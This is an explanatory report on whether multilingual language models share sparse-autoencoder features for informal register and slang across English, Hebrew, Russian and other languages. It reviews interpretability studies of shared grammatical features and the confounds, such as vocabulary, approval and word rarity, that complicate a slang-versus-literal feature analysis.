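# Whether Multilingual Language Models Share Features for Informal Register Across Languages

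## The question and the concepts it needs

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages. Such a model can read slang, and write it on request, in languages as different as English, Hebrew and Russian. It may use one internal representation of informality for every language, or it may have learned each language's casual vocabulary separately.

The English word *fire* refers to something burning in "a big fire in London", but it is casual praise in "that movie was straight fire". Russian has a near counterpart in *огонь* (*ogon'*), which can mean a fire that people sit around, or "awesome", as in *этот фильм — огонь* ("this film is fire"). A fire that burns down a city is a different word, *pozhar*. A model that handles both languages has to distinguish the literal use from the slang use in each. The question is whether it marks both slang uses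 in the same way, using a shared part of its internal state.

*Fire* is an easy case because Russian and English happen to share the metaphor. Russian *жесть* (*zhest'*) literally means tinplate and, as slang, something brutal or outrageous, but English has no slang use of tinplate. If a model responded internally to *zhest'* as it does to *straight fire*, a shared word or image could not explain the similarity. Informality could, but so could strong feeling, since both expressions are exclamations. Telling such explanations apart is much of the difficulty of the subject.

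### Register, slang, formality and politeness

A register is a way of using language suited to a situation, such as casual talk or official writing. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, describe a register by its situation, the words and grammar common in that situation, and the function that connects them. They contrast register with style, which in linguistics means the language habits of a person or group. They place formality closer to register, although computer scientists usually treat it as style.

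Informal register is the casual way of speaking or writing, and much of it involves no slang. "I don't think she's coming, so let's just go" contains none, but it would be out of place in a contract. Informal and formal language also differ in grammar. In *Neurobiber*, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built software that detects 96 linguistic traits, including pronouns and passives, and looked for the main dimensions along which web texts vary. One dimension ran from discussion forums and question-and-answer pages to technical reports and encyclopedia articles. It closely matched a contrast linguists have long known, in which texts at the forum end are marked by personal pronouns and contractions, and texts at the encyclopedia end by densely packed nouns and prepositions.

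Slang is a narrower category of informal, often short-lived vocabulary that also signals membership of a group. *slang.gr as a Large-Scale Crowdsourced Resource for Non-Standard Greek* (2026) collects definitions that emphasize how slang binds insiders together and shuts outsiders out. Slang can therefore be very local, even within one language. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a jacket that one speaker calls *excellent* and another *blazing*. The two words mean the same thing there, but that use of *blazing* comes from the United States, and in British slang the word expresses anger.

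People also disagree about what counts as slang. Sun and colleagues had three people annotate each of a large set of film-subtitle sentences and obtained 7,488 sentences containing slang. At least two annotators picked out the same slang term in only 2,256 of these, under a third. Some of that disagreement carries over into any study that sorts words into slang and literal uses.

Formality is where a text falls on the scale from casual to official. Politeness is the respect or social distance that a speaker shows towards the person they address or mention. The two often go together, but "Could you possibly shift your car, mate?" is polite and informal, while "Vacate the premises" is formal and not especially polite.

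English speakers express both mainly through their choice of words. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023) describes formality as generally subjective in English but governed by built-in rules in other languages. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), a study of translation from English into 14 languages, covers two kinds of such rules. French and many other languages have a familiar and a polite word for "you", so a translator of "your daughter" has to know who is talking to whom. Japanese and Korean have honorifics, forms that express courtesy or respect for rank. Japanese speakers convey respect, humility and social distance through verb inflection, as *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) notes.

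Korean shows most clearly that formality and politeness are different. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists six speech styles, which speakers mark in the verb ending, and groups them into four because two are going out of use. All four requests below mean "create an account".

| Formality | Attitude to the hearer | Verb in the request |
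|---|---|---|
| Formal | Raising | 해주십시오 (*haejusipsio*) |
| Formal | Lowering | 해줘라 (*haejwora*) |
| Informal | Polite | 해줘요 (*haejwoyo*) |
| Informal | Basic | 해줘 (*haejwo*) |

Korean's formal styles depend on the social positions of speaker and hearer, and its informal styles go with some intimacy. A request can therefore be informal and polite, or formal and condescending. A single score from "informal" to "formal" does not capture these differences in politeness.

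Language models also have trouble judging which Korean speech level a reply uses. In *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), they tended to confuse the informal polite style with the formal raising one. Their agreement with human annotators was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 once the researchers added a simple check of the verb endings. Other experiments that use a language model to grade formality in languages with honorifics may have the same problem.

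Register and politeness are both pragmatic concepts: distinctions about how people use language with one another, beyond the literal meaning of the words.

### The residual stream and its directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, a small model that Google released in 2024, it has 3,584 numbers. The model is a stack of layers (42 in this case), and every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

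$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The model uses the vector after the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

The updates draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at *fire* in "that movie was straight fire" can carry information about *movie* and *straight*. In "a big fire in London", the vector at *fire* can carry information about "a big" but not about *London*. How clearly a vector separates slang from literal use therefore depends partly on whether the clue comes before the word.

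A vector is also an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further a token's vector extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To compare two directions $u$ and $v$ they use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

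The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. In 3,584 dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.017 above or below 0. Even a cosine of 0.3 would be far outside chance for random vectors. However, the directions inside a trained model are not random, so a fair baseline has to come from other directions in the same model.

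### Sparse autoencoders

Single entries of the residual stream rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To separate these concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the model's vectors. The SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

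The encoder decides which dictionary entries are active, and how strongly. For a vector $h$ it computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\theta_i$ is a learned threshold that is zero or above. (Some SAEs use zero for every threshold.) The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active entries:

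$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each entry $i$ is a feature with an activation strength $f_i$, which changes from token to token, and a fixed decoder vector $d_i$, which is the direction the feature adds when active. Training penalises the SAE for differences between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ and for having many features active at once.

A toy version has three numbers per vector and four features. Let the decoder vectors be $d_1 = (1,0,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1,0)$, $d_3 = (0,0,1)$ and $d_4 = (0,-0.6,0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same four vectors as its weights, set all offsets to zero and put every threshold at 0.5. Three invented vectors for the fire words then give:

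| Text up to the token | Vector $h$ | Encoder values $z$ | Active features | Rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a big fire" | (2.5, 0.2, 0.4) | (2.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 1 | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| "that movie was straight fire" | (1.2, 2.0, 0.3) | (1.2, 2.0, 0.3, −0.96) | 1 and 2 | (1.2, 2.0, 0) |
| "этот фильм — огонь" | (0.9, 1.7, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.7, 0.8, −0.38) | 1, 2 and 3 | (0.9, 1.7, 0.8) |

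Feature 1 is active on all three sentences and might represent burning or the word itself. Feature 2 is active only on the slang uses, in both languages, so it is a candidate for informal register. Feature 3 is active only on the Russian sentence and may only indicate Russian text; testing a literal Russian sentence would help settle that. The SAE sets values below the threshold to zero, so the rebuilt vector is an approximation. Because the SAE outputs only numbers, a researcher guesses all the labels from the pattern of activity.

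The SAE uses one dictionary for every language the model reads, so feature 2 has the same decoder vector whether the text is English or Russian. This makes it possible to count shared features. But training does not require each concept to be represented by a single feature. An SAE might represent "informal English" and "informal Russian" as two features with almost parallel decoder vectors, and a simple count would miss what they have in common.

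### Three hypotheses

Under the separate memorisation hypothesis, the model learns each language's slang independently. It stores *blazing* as American praise and *zhest'* as a Russian exclamation, with no general representation of casual speech connecting them. This is plausible because slang words are local and short-lived, and outsiders find their meanings hard to guess.

A second possibility is a language-neutral concept, a single representation of informality that the model uses across languages and expresses in each language's own words. Speakers everywhere talk differently to friends and to officials, and learning this pattern once would use less of a network's limited capacity than learning it separately for each language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that very different languages share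 representations of grammatical concepts. Grammar may be the easier case, though, because languages mark a plural or a past tense more uniformly than they mark a casual tone.

The remaining hypothesis is an English-anchored hub. Most large models are trained on far more English than any other language, so their shared representation of informality might represent casual English rather than informality in general, with other languages connected to it more or less well.

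A model probably has both shared and language-specific features for informal register. It could have a few shared features and many that respond to the slang of one language, or it could share more features at some layers than at others. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes SAEs trained on one layer of a model for more than 70 languages, and classifies the 16,384 features of one variant as about 76% universal, 6% script-specific, 1.4% language-specific and 16% mixed. These percentages cover features of every kind, so they don't show which categories the features for informal register belong to.

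### What "shared" can mean

Researchers use at least four criteria for calling a representation shared. The most direct is that the same feature is active on slang in several languages. Another is that the features, even if they are separate dictionary entries, have decoder vectors with high cosine similarity. Both criteria describe how a model represents text it is given, and a feature can activate reliably on slang without influencing the text the model generates.

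Researchers can test that influence with an intervention called steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and observe how the output changes. If one direction makes English, Hebrew and Russian text more casual, the model uses something shared across those languages. The most demanding version of the test uses held-out languages, which the model's training data included but which researchers did not use to find the features. The languages they did use are called source languages. An effect in a held-out language without any refitting is called zero-shot transfer.

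The hypotheses make different predictions for these tests:

| Test | Separate memorisation | Language-neutral concept | English-anchored hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature active | Different features for each language's slang, apart from chance overlap | The same features in every language, at similar strength | The same features, most strongly active on English |
| Directions align | Slang features of two languages no closer than unrelated features | Close to one another, with no language at the centre | Each language closer to English than to the others |
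| Same effect of steering | A direction from English slang leaves Russian formality alone or damages the text | More casual text in each language, in its own idiom | More casual text, with English words slipping in |
| Effect in held-out languages | None | Present wherever the model knows the language well enough | Present, but weaker or more English in tone where the link to English is weak |

Separate memorisation is the easiest of the three to refute, because it predicts no effect where the other two predict one. Even so, a positive result needs controls. Slang is often emotional, and a model could share features for enthusiasm across languages without sharing features for register. A large change to the residual stream can also garble the output, and a judge might mistake garbled text for casual text.

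The neutral concept and the English hub are much harder to tell apart, because both predict shared features and transfer and they differ mostly in degree. A weaker effect in Amharic than in German would fit a hub, but it would also fit a neutral concept in a model that was trained on little Amharic and writes it poorly. Asymmetries are more informative. If a feature tracks slang in Russian and Hebrew but not in English, and its direction still makes English words more likely, the model has some bias towards English. That bias might be in the representation of register, or only in the final step where the model turns vectors into words.

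*A Universal Vibe?* (2026), by Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, is the main attempt to run these tests on informal register. They study Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model tuned to follow instructions. They look for features in English, Hebrew and Russian, using words that have both literal and slang senses, and then steer the model in those languages and in six held-out ones: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. The first version of the study is from March 2026, and a revised version was accepted at EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language processing. Where the two differ, this report uses the revised numbers.

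## Shared features for grammar and meaning

Most of what researchers know about shared features comes from studying grammar and word meaning. Both are convenient to study because a plural noun, or the opposite of "small", has a clear equivalent in many languages, and any speaker of the language can check whether a model's output is correct.

### Number, tense and gender

Brinkmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Meta trained Llama on text that was more than 90% English, while Cohere built Aya for 23 languages. If shared grammar features depended on a balanced mix of languages, Aya should have had many more of them.

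The researchers first identified the features that represent each grammatical concept in each language. They took sentences in Aya's 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which every word has labels for properties such as number, tense, gender and case. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's residual stream at layer 16, halfway through the model, summed over the tokens of the sentence. They also trained an SAE on the same layer of each model, using mostly English text. Finally, they estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced each probe's prediction and kept the top 32 features per probe.

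The lists for different languages shared many features. Brinkmann and colleagues measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For some concepts it reached 50%, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. Lists for different concepts overlapped far less, by 13.9% on average, so general-purpose features that appear on every list cannot explain the overlap between languages. Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, with a few exceptions.

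To test whether the probes depended on these features, the researchers ablated them by setting their activations to zero. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%, so the probes depended mainly on features shared by many languages, not just two.

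However, because a probe is not part of the model, it can detect information at layer 16 that the model never uses when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing features altered translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one multilingual feature by hand for each of tense, number and gender, and set it to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded. They then checked whether the translation had changed, for instance from present to past.

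Editing one feature was often enough to change the targeted grammatical property, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it. For some concepts, however, editing a single feature often failed. On more natural sentences, some edits had no effect or produced garbled text, and the right edit strength depended on both the concept and the language. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had much less effect on the generated text.

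### Removing a feature and adding one

Ablation and steering answer different questions. With an SAE feature, both replace the natural activation $f_i$ with a chosen value $c$, which changes the residual stream from $h$ to

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation sets $c = 0$, and steering sets $c$ above the feature's normal value. If a behaviour breaks down under ablation, the feature is necessary for it. If steering produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, the feature is sufficient for it, at least in that context.

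In the toy SAE from the previous section, feature 2 had a strength of 2.0 on "that movie was straight fire". Setting it to zero changes the vector from (1.2, 2.0, 0.3) to (1.2, 0, 0.3). If the model then continued the text as if the film were burning, feature 2 was necessary for it to treat *fire* as praise. The feature was inactive in "a big fire", and setting it to 2.0 there changes the vector from (2.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (2.5, 2.2, 0.4). If the model then continued as if the fire were excellent, feature 2 would be enough to produce the slang reading.

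Neither result implies the other. A model may have two features that do the same job, so removing one changes nothing, even though adding either would work. *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), shows how much this matters in practice. They looked for features that start a translation in a small version of Gemma 2, using four settings that combined English, Chinese and Japanese in different ways. The same 22 features were regularly active in all four. The researchers then tested removing and doubling each feature, and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

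Only one of the 22 features behaved as a translation feature should. Doubling it raised quality in all four settings, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered quality by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It kept working when the researchers extended the test to 23 settings in six languages. The effects of the other 21 were small or varied in direction between settings. In Gemma 3, the next generation of the model, the researchers again found 22 recurring features, and again only one passed both tests. Another feature, at layer 12, was necessary but not sufficient. Removing it lowered quality by 10 to 20 points in every setting, but doubling it also lowered quality.

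A feature that is active in several languages may be part of a shared mechanism, but its activity alone does not prove this. The same is true for slang as for translation.

### Early, middle and late layers

An SAE covers one layer. Researchers can train a separate SAE for every layer, but then each may learn the same persistent feature again, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP's output at that layer and all later ones:

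$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = b_{\ell'} + \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_{\ell}$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell \to \ell'}$ holds the directions those features add at layer $\ell'$. Researchers can then trace which features activate which later ones, up to the word the model predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough in all three to remain in their simplified diagrams. They then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model answered each prompt with a synonym of "small" in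 the prompt's language. To get this result, they had to set the synonym features to about six times their natural strength. They could also swap "small" for "hot", or one output language for another, while the rest of the computation stayed the same.

These are a few hand-picked prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also compared paragraphs with their translations, which was a broader test. The same features were active on both versions far more often in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, and more often in Haiku than in a smaller model. English was still privileged, in that the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct links to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents.

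They could not vary the amount of English in Haiku's training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of English by training their own small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest equally. They also trained one model without English.

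They scored each CLT feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. The average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features can develop without English or any dominant language. They may need a certain depth, because a model with only four layers did not have this rise and fall.

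In the last layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a small set of features that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Replacing one language's set with another's made the right word in the second language much more likely, although making that word the model's first choice usually took further adjustment.

The share of English in the training data affected how well some languages could use the shared features. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English failed. A group of features for men and women was missing, although it was active in most of the other languages. Adding that group's directions to the residual stream produced the correct answer. In the model trained on 50% English, the group appeared for Arabic without this intervention. The way the models split Arabic words into fragments also contributed to their difficulties.

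Harrasse and colleagues also report that the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English by about 77% when the training data is 20% English, and by 84% when it is 90% English. These figures are hard to accept, because the researchers call a feature specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet that condition for two languages only if its activating sequences were split exactly in half between them, so the overlap should be close to zero.

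These models also handled some grammar separately for each language. They relied mostly on language-specific features to predict the right preposition after "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup").

### The order of language and content

A model that translates a sentence has to get both the content and the language right. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order in which the two become available inside a model. They collected sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They then reran the bad translation, each time replacing the last prompt token's residual stream at a single layer with the vector from the good translation.

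The new vector could help because it carried the sentence's content, or because it had a more general effect, such as making the model write in English. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer also tried a vector from the good translation of a different sentence, the average vector of all the good translations, and the existing vector plus the difference between the good and bad averages. Only the vector from the matching sentence carried that sentence's content in particular.

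The push towards English came first. In pairs where the good translation was into English and the bad one into another language, the output switched to English between layers 15 and 16. At this depth, it made no difference which sentence the vector came from. The output's score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matching vector, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a vector from another sentence.

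The content appeared one layer later. Qian and Scherrer found the clearest evidence of this in a four-choice reading test, using questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the vector from the same question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a vector from another question, or the average vector, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

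The choice of a particular language other than English mostly came around layer 24, and the swap had less control over it. At best, it changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Two other models went through the same stages in the same order:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Particular target language |
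|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the change was more gradual, so the first two stages are harder to separate.

Qian and Scherrer also found a bias towards English without swapping anything. While Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, they applied the model's final word-predicting step to the vectors at earlier layers. The probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The English source text may explain part of this. Together, the experiments still suggest that a model can develop shared middle layers without English, but that one trained mostly on English is likely to have an English bias in them.

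The study also shows that a failed intervention with SAE features does not rule out a shared direction in the model. When Qian and Scherrer swapped whole vectors, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English, but when they added or removed a few carefully chosen SAE features instead, no more than 5% were. SAE features captured the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk well, yet changing them at the last token did not change the output language. The experiments intervened only at the last token, so they do not rule out that other token positions carry the choice of language.

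### Why slang is a harder case

Models use the most similar components for grammar when the languages share the grammatical feature. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how five families of models match a verb to its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks", in 29 languages. They identified the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the correct verb form. These heads were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, but much less similar between those languages and ones whose verbs don't change. English verbs change only in the third person singular, and in those cases the heads used for English were closer to those used for the first group.

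Number and tense are well suited to shared features. The plural has much the same function in Russian as in English, and linguists can give both the same label. Grammatical categories don't match perfectly, though. Finnish has many more cases than German, and nouns with the same meaning can have different genders in different languages. Word meanings often correspond too. "Small" and *petit* have matching opposites because both describe size, which works the same way in France as in England.

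A model can learn less about slang from other languages. *Blazing* means different things in American and British slang because each group of speakers settled on its own use, and a model cannot learn those uses from Russian. In this respect slang may have more in common with prepositions, which Harrasse and colleagues' models handled separately in each language, than with plurals. Languages could still share the casual effect of choosing a slang word, but a model would have to represent that effect separately from the word's meaning. If it does, the shared part seems to be small. In *A Universal Vibe?*, only about ten features were on the slang lists of all three languages (English, Hebrew and Russian), while more than 200 were on only one language's list.

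## Isolating informal use from the words themselves

Researchers usually look for features that represent a concept by comparing a model's activations on texts with and without that concept. For informal register, they would compare informal texts with formal ones. But if only the informal texts contain words like *dude* and *homie*, the comparison will pick out features that are active on those words, whether or not the model represents informal register in general.

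Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem in features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary text. Worked solutions contain many words like *wait* and *but*, so the researchers inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, they had a language model write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated, and no feature passed every test.

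SAEs may even favour such cues. Suppose the vector for a concept has one component of size $a$ that is always the same, such as the trace of a recurring word, and a varying component of typical length $b$ spread over $n$ other directions. Ma and colleagues analyse an idealised SAE that has one feature per direction and pays a penalty $\lambda$ on total activation. Its best solution shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and drops those that are smaller than that:

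$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(h_i)\,\max\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the recurring component shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so most of them fall below the threshold of 0.2, and the SAE keeps at most about 5% of their combined squared length. Because casual speech takes many forms while a popular slang word is always the same word, an SAE might form a clean feature for the word more readily than for the register.

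### The same word in two uses

*A Universal Vibe?* separates informal use from vocabulary by choosing words with more than one sense and comparing their literal and slang uses. *Sick* is literal in "I think I better go home before I'm sick" and slang in "My car's got fresh 20's, they look sick!" Kialy and colleagues read the model's activations only at the target word. A feature that is active on *sick* regardless of its sense is equally active in both groups, so the comparison excludes it.

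| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target terms | 130 | 18 | 15 |
| Labelled instances | 2,835 | 4,527 | 1,259 |
| Slang | 968 | 1,776 | 538 |
| Literal | 1,857 | 2,751 | 721 |
| Sources | Film subtitles, web text | Theatre texts, forums, song lyrics | Posts on VKontakte and Telegram |

An instance is one target term in one sentence, and there are 8,621 in all, including ten English ones with no clear label. People wrote all of the sentences. The Hebrew numbers changed a great deal between versions of the study. The first version reported 6,559 Hebrew sentences, 4,366 of them slang, so slang went from two thirds of the Hebrew data to 39%. The new unit of counting doesn't explain the drop, since a sentence with two target terms now counts twice.

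Most of the literal sentences come from the same sources as the slang ones. This matters because, as Sun and colleagues point out, earlier tests of slang detection took slang from dictionaries and ordinary sentences from the news, so a model could succeed by recognising the source. The English data may still have a mild form of this problem, because the first version of *A Universal Vibe?* lists subtitles and web text as sources of slang but only subtitles as a source of literal uses.

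Some sentences came with labels, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the others. The researchers checked it against their own judgement on balanced samples:

| | Sample | Precision (share of "slang" labels that were right) | Recall (share of real slang it found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Hebrew | 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

They give no figures for Russian. The Hebrew result amounts to four literal uses out of 50 labelled as slang. Literal uses are more common in the full Hebrew data than in the balanced sample, so if GPT-4o-mini had labelled all of it with the same error rates, about 13% of the slang labels would be wrong.

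Kialy and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels cannot hide a strong, recurring contrast. That is reasonable for random errors, which shrink the measured difference by making the two groups more alike. Systematic errors would be worse. If the labeller tended to call excited sentences slang, the contrast would partly reflect excitement. A sample with four or five errors is too small to rule this out.

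### A few words supply most of the slang

The English slang is varied, but the Hebrew and Russian slang comes mostly from a handful of words. These are the five most common slang terms in each language, with their literal meanings and their share of the slang instances:

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *off* (5.7%) | אש, "fire" (26.6%) | бомба, "bomb" (12.6%) |
| 2 | *man* (5.7%) | מת, "dead" (19%) | жесть, "tinplate" (11.9%) |
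| 3 | *hit* (4.6%) | דפוק, "broken" (14.1%) | пушка, "cannon" (11.9%) |
| 4 | *check* (3.7%) | רצח, "murder" (11.1%) | треш, "trash" (11.0%) |
| 5 | *bad* (2.9%) | פצצה, "bomb" (7.7%) | огонь, "fire" (10.6%) |
| Together | 22.6% | 78.5% | 58% |

Kialy and colleagues score each feature by how much more often it is active on slang uses of words than on literal ones. They pool all of a language's words, so common words influence the score most. A feature can therefore look like a feature for Hebrew slang even if it responds to the slang uses of only two or three words.

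Pooling also weakens the control over vocabulary. Suppose one word occurs 90 times as slang and 10 times literally, and another 10 times as slang and 90 times literally. A feature that is active on every instance of the first word and never on the second would be active on 90% of the slang uses and 10% of the literal ones. It would look like an excellent slang feature, even though it does not distinguish the two senses of either word. The same-word design prevents this only if each word has a similar balance of senses, or if researchers calculate the difference within each word before averaging. *A Universal Vibe?* reports the balance for each language but not for each word.

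Such an imbalance could even produce shared features. If *fire* were mostly slang in both the Hebrew and the Russian data, a feature for fire in any sense would score well in both languages. The English data partly guards against this, because a feature must also be among the most slang-associated in English to join the shared core, and no single word accounts for more than 6% of the English slang.

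The strongest shared features also don't seem to be about fire or bombs. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's output weights shows which words the feature makes more likely. For the two highest-scoring shared features at layer 20, the top words include *dudes*, *guys*, *funky*, *homie*, *vibes* and *coolest*.

### What changes along with the sense

Even if the words were perfectly balanced, the slang and literal uses would differ in more than register. A sentence that uses *fire* literally is likely to be about buildings, camping or history, while one that uses it as slang is probably about a film, a song or a meal, and expresses approval. Words for fire and bomb, both used as praise, account for 34% of the Hebrew slang instances and 23% of the Russian ones. A shared feature could therefore represent enthusiastic approval rather than informality, since people can also express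 such approval in a formal speech.

One Russian feature looks very much like a feature for praise. It is active on 21% of Russian slang instances and 2% of literal ones, and the words it makes more likely include *amazing*, *fantastic* and *good*. It isn't part of the shared core, but it shows that the same-word contrast does find features for praise. The top words of the shared features include both praise (*coolest*, *awesome*) and casual ways to refer to people that express no particular opinion (*dudes*, *fellas*).

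Approval cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the slang is not praise. Most of the common English terms are neutral or depend on context, *dafuk* ("broken") is an insult when applied to a person, and *zhest'* and *tresh* often express dismay. A response to strong feeling, positive or negative, would explain more of the data, and so would a response to unusual meanings. The design holds the word constant, but a word's slang sense is often rarer than its literal sense, and a feature could respond to that difference.

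Some evidence suggests that models confuse slang with rarity. Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities that three older models assigned to a slang word and its plain paraphrase in the same sentence. On 32 test sentences, the models were worse at detecting slang when they assigned the slang word a relatively high probability, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.46. The researchers also found no sign that GPT-3 represents slang as a special kind of language, and suggest that it may treat slang uses as rare meanings of words. That finding is based on how GPT-3 represents dictionary definitions, so it is weak evidence about the internal features of a newer model.

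Kialy and colleagues reply that register cannot be cleanly separated from meaning. This is true of the words in their data, since calling a film *fire* in the slang sense also praises it. People who study formality have the same difficulty. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* that it is hard to tell whether a sentence seems informal because of its style or because its subject is trivial.

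Styles also tend to occur together. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, ran a classifier over a million tweets and found that humour tended to occur with excitement, and politeness with happiness. They warn of "style drift", in which changing one style of a text changes others too.

This makes register and emotion hard but not impossible to separate, since a person can be casual without being excited and can praise something formally. The difficulty explains why the same-word design cannot remove the confound, but it gives no reason to think that the shared features represent register rather than the things that accompany it.

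### Contrasts that would separate them

Researchers could test each shared feature on sentences where the explanations disagree. The first sentence in the table comes from *A Universal Vibe?* and the other five are invented. The columns show where a feature of each kind should be active:

| Sentence | Approval | Strong feeling | Unusual word sense | Informal register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That movie was straight fire." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
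| "The orchestra gave a magnificent performance." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "That party was trash." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm gonna crash at Tom's tonight." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Dunno, I'll ask him later." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "The argument rests on a weak foundation." | No | No | Partly | No |

Researchers could start by using the existing data to score the features separately on words of praise, such as *ogon'* and *bomba*, and on negative words, such as *zhest'* and *tresh*. A feature that distinguishes slang from literal use only for the words of praise probably represents approval.

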